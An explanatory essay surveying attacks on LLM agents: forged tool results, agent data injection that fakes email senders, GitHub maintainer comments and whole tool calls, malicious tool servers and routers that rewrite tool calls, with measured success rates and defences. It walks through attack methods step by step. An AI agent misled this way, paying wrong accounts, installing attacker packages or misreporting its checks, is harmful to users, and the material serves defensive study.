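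A language model has no line of code that treats a sender's name as permission to pay. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a proposal for restricting what agents do, points out that the model decides what to do at runtime, based on the user's prompt and whatever it observes, so nobody knows in advance everything the agent might do. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, contrast this with ordinary cloud services, whose logic is fixed code kept separate from their data.

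A specification would be hard to write even if the model were perfectly obedient. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a phone app's developer can list the permissions the app needs because it has a fixed purpose. An agent has only a task in natural language, and the right permissions change with the task. "Summarise issue 7745" requires less access than "comment on issue 7745", and the agent might receive one request immediately after the other.

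So a defender can't patch a model the way a programmer patches `malloc`. But nobody, including the attacker, can calculate exactly what a false result will do. The same text might work on one attempt and fail on the next.

The four-line program that calls `malloc` always exits normally under a kernel that isn't malicious, but an agent can make mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) observes that even when all the data is trustworthy, a model can misread the user's intentions or make unnecessary tool calls, with consequences similar to those of an attack. So if an agent pays the wrong account, an investigator can't be sure that anyone falsified a tool result.

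The changed account number is an exception to much of this, because the attack can succeed even if the model reads everything correctly. The flaw is that neither the model nor the harness checks the number before making the payment. A harness could do that with ordinary code.

One of Dongol's enclave examples shows what the check would need. An enclave holds a table of keys and values, and the host software outside it suggests which slot contains a given key. For key 33, an honest host suggests slot 2, and the enclave returns the value 3. A malicious host suggests slot 0, and the enclave returns 1, the value for key 11. The fix is for the enclave to check in its own table, which the host can't alter, that the suggested slot contains key 33. If it doesn't, the enclave finds the right slot itself.

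An agent can do much the same if its harness already has Acme's account number on file. If the invoice is the agent's only source for the number, the agent has nothing to check that number against.

### Keys, hardware and doubt

An enclave can hold secret keys, and its hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement about which code is running. A language model by itself has neither. It can't hide a key from the harness, and it needs the harness to contact Acme or verify a signature.

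However, developers can protect the harness. Forough and colleagues describe a design in which a single protected virtual machine contains the agent's model, memory, credentials and the rules for its tool calls, while external services remain outside it. This design would bring the agent much closer to the situation in the Iago paper.

Without such protection, an attack by the host machine is only loosely an Iago attack. Preamble's *ToolJack* (2026) demonstrated how an attacker who had already compromised the user's computer could replace genuine tool responses, but such an attacker might well be able to change the harness too. A remote tool server fits the pattern better, since it usually has no access to the agent's memory and can only send answers.

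Models do have one advantage over old code. `malloc` uses any address that passes its few built-in checks. A model might detect that Acme's account number has changed since last month and flag it to the user, even if no programmer wrote that check.

That works only if the context contains something that conflicts with the false result, such as an earlier invoice. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) gives the example of a compromised server that replaces "true" with "false" in the response to a safety check. A single changed word gives very little reason for suspicion. If the model accepts a false result, the user may also become less likely to question it. *When MCP Servers Attack* argues that disinformation is more persuasive in the model's authoritative voice than on the open internet.

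### The confused deputy

Security researchers often compare prompt injection to a different problem, the confused deputy. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, let users name a file for debugging output.

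Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain what went wrong. The compiler had permission to update the system's billing file, but ordinary users didn't. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system checked only the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records. The compiler had some authority from the user and some of its own, and the system didn't distinguish between them.

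An agent with access to a bank account is in a similar position. Someone who writes a note on an invoice can't make payments from the user's account, but the agent reading the note can. David C therefore recommends thinking of prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". This view explains better than the Iago comparison why an outsider who controls no tools can be so dangerous. It also suggests giving the agent less authority as a precaution.

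Capabilities, the usual remedy for a confused deputy, are harder to apply to language models. A capability is a reference to a file or other resource that carries the permission to use it, and Hardy's subtitle is "or why capabilities might have been invented". With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler permission to write the debugging file, and couldn't have given it permission to write the billing file without having that permission. But The Record reported in its coverage of David C's post that the traditional fixes don't apply to language models. Part of the reason may be that permission attached to a file stays attached, whereas text from the user and text from an invoice end up in the same context.

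The confused deputy is a less helpful model for the changed account number. The user authorised a payment to Acme, nobody asked the agent for anything else, and the agent used its authority as intended, but with the wrong number. The Iago comparison leads more directly to the relevant questions of who supplied the number and whether the agent could check it.

The programmer Simon Willison faced a related naming problem in August 2026, when a reader of his post about an exploit pointed out that the model had never followed any malicious instructions from the website involved. Willison agreed and updated the post, calling the exploit a "confused environment attack" because it came from the environment around the agent (Willison, 2026). The term also describes the changed account number quite well, but it covers environments set up by outsiders, which the strict definition of an Iago attack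 does not.

The terms "confused deputy" and "Iago attack" are compatible, since the first describes whose authority the attacker uses and the second describes how the attacker gets to use it. The OpenSSL server that printed its private key under an Iago attack was also a confused deputy, because it could read the key and the kernel couldn't.

Sometimes the confused deputy and the Iago attack each fit a different step of the same attack. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) examines systems in which one agent delegates work to others and trusts their reports. A malicious web page turns one of these sub-agents into a confused deputy, and the attacker's request then appears in its report as the output of a trusted agent. The attack on the sub-agent isn't an Iago attack, because the web page's author is an outsider. But the agent that delegated the work receives a false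 answer from the party it asked, which is much closer to what a program receives from a malicious kernel.

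## Can someone who only writes web content forge what a tool reports?

Choi and colleagues found that a stranger can often make an AI assistant misreport who sent an email by writing a fake second message into its body. The attacker doesn't need control of the mail tool, or of a gateway or router that handles its output. When ChatGPT and Claude were connected to email tools and asked who had sent the message, both gave the forged name.

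The technique is called agent data injection. Its threat model assumes that the agent, its tools and the services behind them all work as designed, and that the attacker can only post text where the agent will later fetch it.

The attacker also has to know how the agent formats its data, because the forgery must resemble real data. Choi and colleagues recovered 13 such formats. Eight were available on an attacker's own computer, in output that the agent displays, in open source code, or in a program that they could take apart. The other five existed only on the vendors' servers, so the team got the models to reveal them with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers try to prevent. Jailbreaks don't always work, but *Agent Data Injection*, an undated article from the Vietnamese security firm FPT IS that draws on the team's blog, notes that a vendor's large and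 small models tend to share a format, so an attacker can extract it from whichever is easier to jailbreak.

### Two ways to misread the same text

Choi and colleagues divide the model's input into an instruction, I, and data, D, which they split into trusted and untrusted parts. Trusted data, D_T, is what the tool or the agent generates by its own logic, including metadata such as an email's sender and the record of which tools the agent has called. Untrusted data, D_U, is what outsiders can control, such as the email's body.

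The attacker's text, D_A, always arrives inside the untrusted part, which they write as D_U ‖ D_A. Instruction injection and agent data injection therefore start from the same input, and differ in what the model makes of it:

- Instruction injection: LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))
- Agent data injection: LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The sign ≈ means that the model produces almost the same output in both cases. Under instruction injection, the model responds as if the user or developer had written the attacker's text, and under agent data injection, as if the tool had generated it. In agent data injection, the agent continues the user's task using false information, so a defence that looks for injected commands finds none.

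### Why escaping doesn't help much

SQL injection, an old attack on databases, also depends on misplaced punctuation. A website that looks up a customer puts the customer's name between quotation marks in a database query. If a visitor types a quotation mark as part of the name, the database may treat it as the end of the name and run whatever follows as a command. But the database reads its queries with a parser, so the attacker needs exactly the right character. The website can then protect itself by escaping that character, or adding another mark, often a backslash, so that the parser treats it as ordinary text.

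Many tools return their results in JSON, a text format that separates fields with braces and quotation marks, and they escape quotation marks in much the same way. A parser would keep the forged email inside the body of the real one. The model doesn't use a parser, and Choi and colleagues found that it often mistakes an escaped quotation mark for an unescaped one. They call this probabilistic delimiter injection. Delimiters are characters or sequences that mark where one piece of data ends and another begins, and the model recognises them only with some probability.

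A forgery can succeed without the exact quotation marks that JSON uses. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, forgeries in JSON data succeeded in 41.8% of attempts with escaped quotation marks, 43.3% with curly quotation marks, and 38.8% with dollar signs. These look like fractions of 67 attempts, in which case only three attempts separate the best from the worst. Whether the fake record was complete mattered far more. Across six models, complete fake records succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, while stray fake fields that didn't form a valid record succeeded 11.8% to 20.0% of the time.

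Models can read past formatting errors, presumably because they have learned from a lot of badly formatted text. This is usually helpful, but it leaves defenders without a definite list of characters to escape. Choi and colleagues took the fields that outsiders can write and tried deleting every kind of character that had worked in an attack. On JSON, this cut the attack success rate to 3% or less, but the models' accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses and file paths need some of the same characters. On web pages, the accuracy loss was similar or worse, and up to 26.7% of attacks still succeeded.

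### Three attacks on real products

A web agent's page-reading tool usually gives the model a list of the page's buttons, links and pieces of text instead of its code. Each entry has an identifier, typically a number. When the model chooses an entry to click, the harness looks up the identifier in its own table and clicks the matching element. The attacker can't alter this table, and the model never sees it.

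In the first demonstration, the attacker posts a product review with text that looks like an entry for a "Read More" button but has the number of the page's real "Buy Now" button. Many agents number the elements in order, so the attacker can predict this number. A user then asks the agent to summarise the reviews. The model chooses "Read More" to see the rest of a review, and the harness looks up the number and clicks "Buy Now".

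This attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an open-source agent called Nanobrowser. Antigravity also identified elements by their position on the screen, but the attacker could forge those coordinates too. *Agent Data Injection*, a short post by Choi on the research lab's website, describes how a user's request for a summary led Claude in Chrome to place a one-click order on a test shopping site for a product the user had never asked for.

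The second attack forges the author of a comment. Software projects have public threads, called issues, where people discuss bugs and anyone can suggest a fix. A careful developer might therefore ask a coding agent to apply only the maintainer's fix. This precaution generally worked with genuine comments, because the tool result showed who had written each one and the agents refused to run commands from unknown users.

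An attacker can post a GitHub comment that contains what looks like a second comment, with a maintainer as its author. The fake comment recommends a command that appears to solve the problem under discussion. The model attributes the fake comment to the maintainer, and the agent runs the command on the developer's machine. In one demonstration, the command installed a malicious software package. Choi and colleagues got this to work on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, whether the agent fetched comments through GitHub's command-line program or its MCP server.

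The third attack, on the same three coding agents, forges an entire tool call. A user asks the agent to review a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, and to merge it if it looks good. The agent should fetch the description first and then the code. But the attacker's description includes text that looks like the agent's request for the code, followed by a result showing a harmless change. The model treats the code as already fetched, reviews the fake version, and has the agent merge the real one. In Choi and colleagues' demonstration, the fake result showed a small improvement to a password field, while the actual change inserted the attacker's script into the login page.

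This forgery is broader than the others because it isn't limited to one kind of metadata. An attacker who can invent a tool call can invent any result for it, including a report that a security check found no problems.

### Why approval by the user didn't stop it

By default, all three coding agents ask the user before they run a command. However, the same model that misread the comment writes the explanation the user sees. Claude Code's request for permission to install the malicious package described it "as suggested by maintainer". A developer could open the thread in a browser and see who wrote the suggestion, but people use an agent partly to avoid doing that.

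Accounts differ on when Claude in Chrome asked for approval. Choi and colleagues describe a message shown before the click that named the website but not the button. FPT IS describes a plan that the user approves before the model reads the page, after which the agent clicks without asking again. The product may have changed between tests. Neither the message nor the plan would have shown the user that the agent was about to click "Buy Now".

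The model sometimes notices the attack, but too late. In one run that FPT IS describes, Claude Opus 4.8 placed the order, then recognized that the review was fake and refused to click "OK", which would only have closed the receipt.

According to FPT IS, the team reported its findings to the vendors in January 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged them, but Nanobrowser didn't reply. The click attack still worked on Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 in July 2026. That month, the paper's first author told The Hacker News that the team had not heard of any released or planned fix. FPT IS knew of no attacks outside research.

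### Results by model

The demonstrations show that the attack is possible on these products, but not how often it succeeds. To measure the success rate, Choi and colleagues first tested models without a harness. They wrote 157 test cases with questions such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contains. Most of the JSON data came from live GitHub and Google services, and the web pages were synthetic. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data.

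| Model | Success on JSON | Success on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |

In the web attacks, the attacker could copy the format exactly because real web agents don't escape the brackets in their page summaries. When Choi and colleagues used the wrong characters instead, the success rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to between 20% and 53.3%. That is still high, but the 100% rate reflects the missing escaping more than how models handle broken punctuation.

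FPT IS concludes that a more capable model doesn't solve the problem, because it reads page structure the same way a less capable one does. The figures support this only in part. With JSON, the attack's success rate was fairly similar across the six models. With web pages, the attack worked far less often on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro than on the smaller models in their families, although GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5-mini. The July retest found that the attack can still work on newer Claude models, but it didn't rule out a lower success rate.

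### Results by defence

To test complete agents, Choi and colleagues extended AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks for testing prompt injection. They used 96 of its user tasks and added 108 data injections to its 935 existing instruction injections. Every agent ran on GPT-5.2.

With no added defence, instruction injection succeeded 0.2% of the time and data injection 49.1%. With various defences added, the success rate of instruction injection never exceeded 0.7%, but this says little about the defences, since the model already resisted nearly all of these attacks without them. The comparison also probably overstates the model's resistance to instruction injection. AgentDojo appeared in 2024, so developers had time to train against attacks like the ones in it, and newer instruction injections might have succeeded more often. Nobody had had the same chance to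 prepare for the data injections.

| Defence | What it does | Successful data injections |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected commands | 50.0% |
| LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck | Checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Separates planning from carrying out the plan | 40.7% |
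| Randomisation | Adds an unpredictable suffix to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | Keeps untrusted data from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls with rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence of data | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the data injections and referred the other 14 to a human. It identified the forged data as the reason for only one referral, so a reviewer would have looked for the wrong problem in the other 13.

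IsolateGPT and CaMeL separate the choice of actions from untrusted data, but a sound plan can still use a forged value. In CaMeL, a second model with no access to tools reads the untrusted text and extracts what the plan needs, and the fake delimiters misled that model. CaMeL's normal mode should have caught more of these cases, but Choi and colleagues found a bug that dropped the label for untrusted data during extraction, and reported it to CaMeL's developers. The 23.1% result therefore applies to that implementation, and the design may do better.

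Strict CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Progent and randomisation completed 81.4% and 83.3% of ordinary tasks but let through more than a fifth of the attacks.

### Random identifiers and process IDs

The click attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, because Atlas gives page elements random codes instead of consecutive numbers. An attacker who posts a review can't know which code the "Buy Now" button will have when an agent later reads the page. If the codes are eight base-16 digits, as the paper's example suggests, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities.

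The web agents that failed and the Apache server that relied on `getpid` both came to depend for their security on properties that nobody had guaranteed. Apache was secure only if process IDs never repeated, and the agents only if outsiders could not supply a matching element number.

Randomness fixes the problem for web agents, but it wouldn't stop a malicious kernel, which chooses the process ID and can return an old one at any time. Atlas is safer because the agent chooses the codes and the reviewer has to write the review without seeing them. A router that receives the finished list could copy the right code.

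Choi and colleagues tested this by giving some attackers the correct code. On web pages, random codes reduced the attack success rate to zero when the attacker used a wrong code or none, but attacks with the correct code succeeded 60% to 100% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5 the rate was 73.3%, more than twice the rate with plain numbers, so a matching random code may make the forgery more convincing.

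For JSON, the defence adds a random suffix to every field name and uses a prompt to tell the model to trust only fields with the correct suffix. Attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time even when the attacker guessed the suffix, which is hard to explain if the defence works only by keeping the suffix secret. The prompt may have made the models more careful about fake fields in general.

Randomisation was less effective in the full agent test, where 28.7% of attacks succeeded. The successful attacks typically added an item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a fake transaction in an account history. When the agent calculated the total, it included the fake transaction despite its wrong suffix. Randomisation also can't protect free-form text such as Markdown, because it needs named fields or identifiers.

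### An outsider with a malicious tool's powers

With only an ordinary user account, an attacker can use agent data injection to control who appears to have sent a message, what a button appears to do, or which checks the agent appears to have made. An Iago attack gives similar control, though agent data injection isn't strictly an Iago attack.

The outsider has less reliable control than a malicious tool does. The outsider can add fake metadata but can't remove the real metadata, so the true sender remains in the result, where the model might notice it. The harness also still has the correct data, and ordinary code that parses the same result would get the right sender every time. The structure arrives intact, and the model misreads it. FPT IS writes that the model "misunderstands nothing" and that the attacker forged the structure before it arrived, which would be true of a malicious tool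 but isn't true here.

*SPILLWAY* (2026), a defence published in November, collects identity fields, such as addresses, from the results of trusted tools and stores each one as a whole value. Before an agent sends something to a target it found in a tool result, the defence checks that the target is among those values and doesn't also appear in free text, unless a separate rule permits it. An address that a stranger wrote in an email body would fail this check, however convincing the formatting. The check could presumably also block legitimate actions if an outsider mentions a genuine address in a message.

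Labelling data by its source looks less promising, at least if the labels are coarse. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, found that models recognised malicious content much better when the agent labelled untrusted material by the channel it came through, such as a tool or another agent. But a channel label can't distinguish a real sender field from one forged in the body, because both arrive in the same tool result.

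Forged histories have also appeared outside the paper by Choi and colleagues. *AGATE* (2026), a proposal for tracking where an agent's data comes from, reconstructs a catalogued vulnerability, CVE-2026-53816, that resembles the fake tool call. In the reconstruction, a forged marker reached the agent's session history on both platforms tested. The paper only modelled a payment that might have followed. AGATE's data checks also blocked something in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, mostly because the agent had reused content for legitimate reasons.

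Checks on identity fields still assume that the tool filled them in with true values. *SPILLWAY* explicitly excludes a tool provider that writes the attacker's values in those fields, and a parser would read those values just as it would read true ones.

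## What can an intermediary do when it controls the messages?

An intermediary that controls the messages can delete the true result and send a false one, so neither the harness nor the model ever receives the original. An outsider who forges a sender's name in the body of an email has less power, because they can't remove the real name and the harness still has the correct data.

An attacker that controls the messages between the harness and a tool can write that tool's results, while one between the harness and the model can also change the model's responses.

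### An invented browser

Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, can read and control the user's Chrome browser through an extension. The application and the extension exchange messages through a relay server. In ToolJack, which Preamble published in March 2026, a researcher took over this exchange. A malicious program already running under the user's account steals the user's session credentials. The attacker uses them to connect to the relay and displace the real extension, and then answers all of Claude's requests to the browser.

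In one test, the user had four tabs open, but Claude reported two that the researcher had invented. When Claude tried to read these pages, the researcher supplied text under the names of trusted websites, and Claude summarised it for the user as genuine. The false results came through the normal channel in the normal format, and the relay's messages carry no signature to show who wrote them.

The researcher also tried to make Claude run a command by putting instructions in the invented pages. All 14 variants failed, from open orders to requests that looked like routine procedure. Claude treated the instructions as suspicious even when the page hid them from human readers. It sometimes also checked a page's claims against a web search, which the attacker didn't control.

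So the researcher controlled what Claude told the user but not which commands it ran. That is encouraging, although, as Preamble acknowledges, a limited set of attempts on one product can't rule out that others would succeed. All of the attempts involved something the user had never requested. If the user had asked Claude to pay an invoice shown in the browser, the researcher could have supplied a false account number without giving Claude any instruction, and Preamble reports no test of this kind.

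Anthropic's security team decided that the attack falls outside its threat model. A program that can read the memory of the user's applications can already record keystrokes, read files and steal credentials, so false browser results add little. For much the same reason, ordinary programs don't check their kernel's return values. Preamble calls the decision reasonable, but the reasoning applies less well to the user's other devices. The relay checks which user is connecting but not which device, so credentials stolen from one machine also work for the browsers on the others. The attacker has no program running on those devices, so false results give it a new capability there.

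### Malicious tool servers

An attacker doesn't need to break into anything if the user installs the attacker's tool. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this works. The researchers altered the names, descriptions, parameters or responses of 304 working tools from a public platform for MCP servers to produce 405 malicious ones. They combined these with 65 user tasks and six attacker goals, such as stopping a process on the user's machine, to get 2,000 test cases.

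Ten models ran the tools for real instead of in a simulation. An attack counted as successful if the final state of the workspace showed that the attacker had reached the goal. The average success rate across 12 types of attack was 40.35%, but it varied widely by attack and model.

| Attack | Average of ten models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool requests information it doesn't need | 76.50% | 98.75% |
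| The tool's response redirects the agent to another tool, which requests such information | 53.75% | 75.00% |
| The tool's response poses as a message from the user | 45.69% | 0.33% |
| The tool returns a false error that only an unrelated action will supposedly fix | 39.21% | 1.31% |
| The tool's description contains an instruction | 20.21% | 48.85% |
| An honest tool retrieves data containing an instruction | 20.00% | 30.00% |

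Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable, because the attacks require an agent that is good at using tools. GPT-5 is an exception for forged-response attacks. It followed text disguised as a user message in 0.33% of cases, apparently one in 305, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini followed it in 91.80%.

The highest numbers in the table may be the least worrying. In the paper's main example of a tool that requests more information than it needs, the extra information is the name of the model, which an agent has little reason to keep secret. GPT-5 supplied such information almost every time, but it might not supply a password as readily.

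Most of the forged responses end with an instruction, so they test whether the model obeys commands from a tool. This benchmark wouldn't count a wrong temperature from a weather server as an attack, and GPT-5's good results don't show that it would notice the error. In the redirection attack, which is closer to a purely false result, the tool reports that it is no longer available and that another tool has replaced it. This sometimes happens with real tools, so following the notice is sensible, and the complete attack succeeded against GPT-5 three times in four.

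Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence that classifies interactions with tools as safe or risky. It reduced the average attack success rate from 40.35% to 28.69%, but agents also completed fewer of the users' tasks (48.91%, down from 56.50%). They note that when the attack is in the tool's response, the tool's description can be legitimate, so inspecting the tool before using it does not reveal the attack.

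### One tool that corrupts another

Unlike a malicious kernel, a malicious tool server answers only the calls to its own tools. *Les Dissonances*, which Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, showed that a malicious tool can still corrupt an honest tool's input or output by getting the agent to call the malicious tool just before or just after the honest one.

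One of their examples involves a tool that finds financial news. It needs a company's stock ticker, the short code that identifies a share, and not the company's name. The attacker provides a tool that claims to convert names into tickers. An agent that has this tool available tends to use it, even when the model already knows the right ticker. The attack then goes like this:

1. The user requests information about a company.
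2. The agent calls the attacker's tool to get the ticker.
3. The attacker's tool returns the ticker of a different company.
4. The agent passes that ticker to the honest tool, which returns correct information about the wrong company.

In one test run, an agent that needed Netflix's share price received the ticker for Nike. Li and colleagues point out that a trading agent might then place the wrong order. As in the attack on `mmap` and `read`, the victim itself passes the false value to the next call, which works as designed.

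A malicious tool can also run after another tool. Li and colleagues built one that was presented as a validator of financial data but added 10% to every share price. Other malicious tools collected private information by requesting it as input. For example, a tool presented as a location checker could request the user's home address if it was in the agent's context.

To find out how common the weakness is, they wrote Chord, a program that designs a malicious tool for each honest tool it tests. They ran it on 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents. Agents called the malicious tool alongside the honest one for 50 of the 66 (about 75%). The malicious tools obtained data connected with 48 of the honest tools (72%) and corrupted the input or output of 45 (68%).

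These counts favour the attacker, since one success in five attempts was enough. The agents also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models might use unnecessary helpers less often. But training a model out of this behaviour completely would be hard, because looking up a ticker instead of relying on memory is usually right.

### Routers on the open market

Developers use routers to reach many models with one key, to save money, or to get access in countries where a provider's own service is restricted. The developer enters the router's address in the agent's settings, so the harness has one encrypted connection to the router, and the router has another to the provider. The router can therefore read the traffic without breaking any encryption.

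*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones collected from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a blog post based on the paper's full text, describes the method. The researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful command can do little damage. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for suspicious network connections, files and processes. They also let credentials pass through the routers to see whether anyone would use them.

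- Nine routers, one paid and eight free, rewrote tool calls so that the agent would run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package.
- Two of the nine did this only under certain conditions. One behaved honestly for the first 50 requests. The other acted only when the agent ran commands without approval, on projects in either of two programming languages.
- Seventeen free routers led to someone using the planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service.
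- One free router led to the loss of cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key had passed through it. The wallet held less than $50.

Nine in 428 is about 2%, but that isn't an estimate for routers in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and it didn't include the services that large companies run or buy. The true numbers within the sample could well be higher. Other routers might attack only under conditions the tests didn't meet, and a router that copies a credential without using it leaves no trace.

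An honest router can still forward traffic to a dishonest one. Crosley repeats the paper's example of a developer who buys access from a reseller. The reseller buys from an aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, a large routing service that forwards requests to the company hosting the model. All four services can read and change the messages, but the developer knows only the reseller.

Liu and colleagues studied such chains by setting up badly secured routers as decoys. The decoys attracted more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and other people then built them into chains that served real users. About 2 billion tokens of model traffic went through them, including 440 Codex sessions that exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of these sessions (91%), Codex was running commands without asking for the user's approval, so a hostile operator could have rewritten a command and Codex would have run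 it. People who end up on cheap relay chains may be less cautious than most, so the 91% figure probably shouldn't be applied to all Codex users.

### Checks on the user's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a user can add without help from the model provider. Crosley reports the results, which all come from synthetic examples.

A policy gate blocks commands that download from unlisted websites or install unlisted packages. It stopped all 1,000 malicious commands in the main test and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless ones. But the gate stopped none when the attacker knew about it and used only listed sources.

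Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. It flagged 89.0% of plain attacks, but only about half of those that changed the name of a package or waited for a trigger. It also wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it caught 43.5% of the plain attacks.

A transparency log records each request and response. It doesn't prevent attacks, but it can help the user work out afterwards which sessions and credentials a bad router had access to.

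None of these can show whether a tool call is the one the model produced, because the user has no original to compare it with. A harness can check only that the call is valid and allowed by its rules.

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 malicious tool calls and had a router insert them, one per run, while four coding agents worked on three real software problems. The agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) blocked none of the calls in any configuration tested.

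Some of those configurations were supposed to be restrictive. Claude Code's plan mode, for example, is meant to let the agent read files but not change anything. Fu and colleagues found that this restriction exists only as text in the model's prompt, so the harness still ran a harmful command the router had inserted. Other configurations have a model review each action, but the review request goes through the same router, which can tamper with it too.

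The result doesn't cover Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so it doesn't show that human approval is useless. A careful person might reject a strange command, though the router can also rewrite the explanation that accompanies it.

In tests with Claude Code, Fu and colleagues then added an allowlist similar to Liu and colleagues' gate. The allowlist blocked only 31% to 44% of the malicious calls. The results probably differ mainly because the two studies used different attacks. Nearly a third of Fu and colleagues' malicious calls create or edit files, and a list of approved websites and packages can't catch a new bug in a file. Having a separate model review the calls blocked 39% to 64%, depending on the reviewer and how the router had inserted the call.

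For this last test, the reviewing model had a direct connection to its provider. In practice, a user with such a connection may not need the router, and one who relies on a router for access may have no way to set up the review.

The user might not notice anything wrong in the finished work either. Across four models, the malicious insertions reduced the agent's task completion rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

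### One changed field

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, examined a subtler attack, in which the router makes a small change to code that the model has written correctly. They divide the model's response, r, into text for the user, x, and the part that the harness acts on, c, such as a tool call with its arguments. The router replaces c with c′, so that the harness receives a different response, r′. The attack succeeds if two conditions hold:

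- exec(c′) ≠ exec(c), meaning that the harness does something different from what the model specified
- view(r′) ≈ view(r), meaning that everything the developer inspects afterwards looks much the same

They tested this on real bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark in Django, a widely used web framework. Five models fixed the bugs while a router altered one edit to introduce a security weakness. They then ran the public tests, which a developer would normally rely on, and a hidden security check.

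The altered code failed the security check in 69.0% of runs, compared with 10.5% for untouched code. It passed the public tests in 51.7% of runs, slightly less than the roughly 60% for untouched code. These are separate rates for the same 60 or so runs, but Luo and colleagues sometimes describe them as if all the insecure code had passed the tests. Since the two rates add up to 120.7%, the code must have both passed the tests and failed the security check in at least 20.7% of runs, and at most 51.7%.

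In a larger test on APPS, a set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the router's change. None of the untouched solutions had the same weakness.

In a demonstration with Claude Code, the model fixed a bug in how Django displays text, and the router changed one line of the fix. The changed line let an attacker insert a script into a web page. All the tests still passed, and the agent reported that it had verified its fix. Functional tests can't be expected to catch this kind of change, because the feature they test still works.

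The attack also works outside coding. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers agents in ten roles, the rewritten responses misdirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks. Prompt injection succeeded in 42.6% when the attacker put it directly in the prompt and in 28.1% when it came through a tool's output. Luo and colleagues warn that the comparison is "not like-for-like", since only prompt injection has to persuade the model.

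### Why training the model doesn't help

Training affects which response a model produces, but in this attack the router changes a harmless response after the model has produced it. Even a model that never made a mistake or obeyed an attacker would provide no protection, because the harness would still run c′ instead of c.

With a direct connection, the harness can assume that c came from the model. Luo and colleagues argue that agents kept this assumption when developers began putting routers between the harness and the model. The user let the router read the messages, which in practice also let it change them.

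At the next step, the model receives the result of an action it didn't output, so it might detect the discrepancy and stop. This may be one reason why the attack on ASB succeeded in 61.9% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 but in more than 94% with each of the other four models. But the model needs an accurate history to detect the discrepancy, and the history passes through the same router, which could alter it.

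Defences in the agent also had limited success. Software that looks for suspicious content caught at most 30% of the altered code in the APPS test and 9% in the Django test, because the code was valid and plausible. CaMeL protects the agent's plan from the data, but a router can change the plan itself. CaMeL initially held the attack's success rate to about 14.5% on AgentDojo, but the rate rose to 50.1% after the attacker made one adjustment.

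Liu et al. and Luo et al. therefore both want providers to sign their models' tool calls, so that the harness can detect changes to them.

### LiteLLM and the incidents since

Many companies run the open-source router LiteLLM themselves, so they don't have to trust an unknown operator, but they still have to trust the software. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. According to Fu and colleagues, these versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Crosley traces the attack to a stolen publishing token.

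Liu and colleagues treat the incident as a large-scale example of rewritten tool calls, because whoever controls the router's software could change every call that passes through it. Luo and colleagues disagree and attribute the damage to malicious code in the package. Their description seems more accurate because, although the attackers could rewrite responses, the harm described in these accounts is theft.

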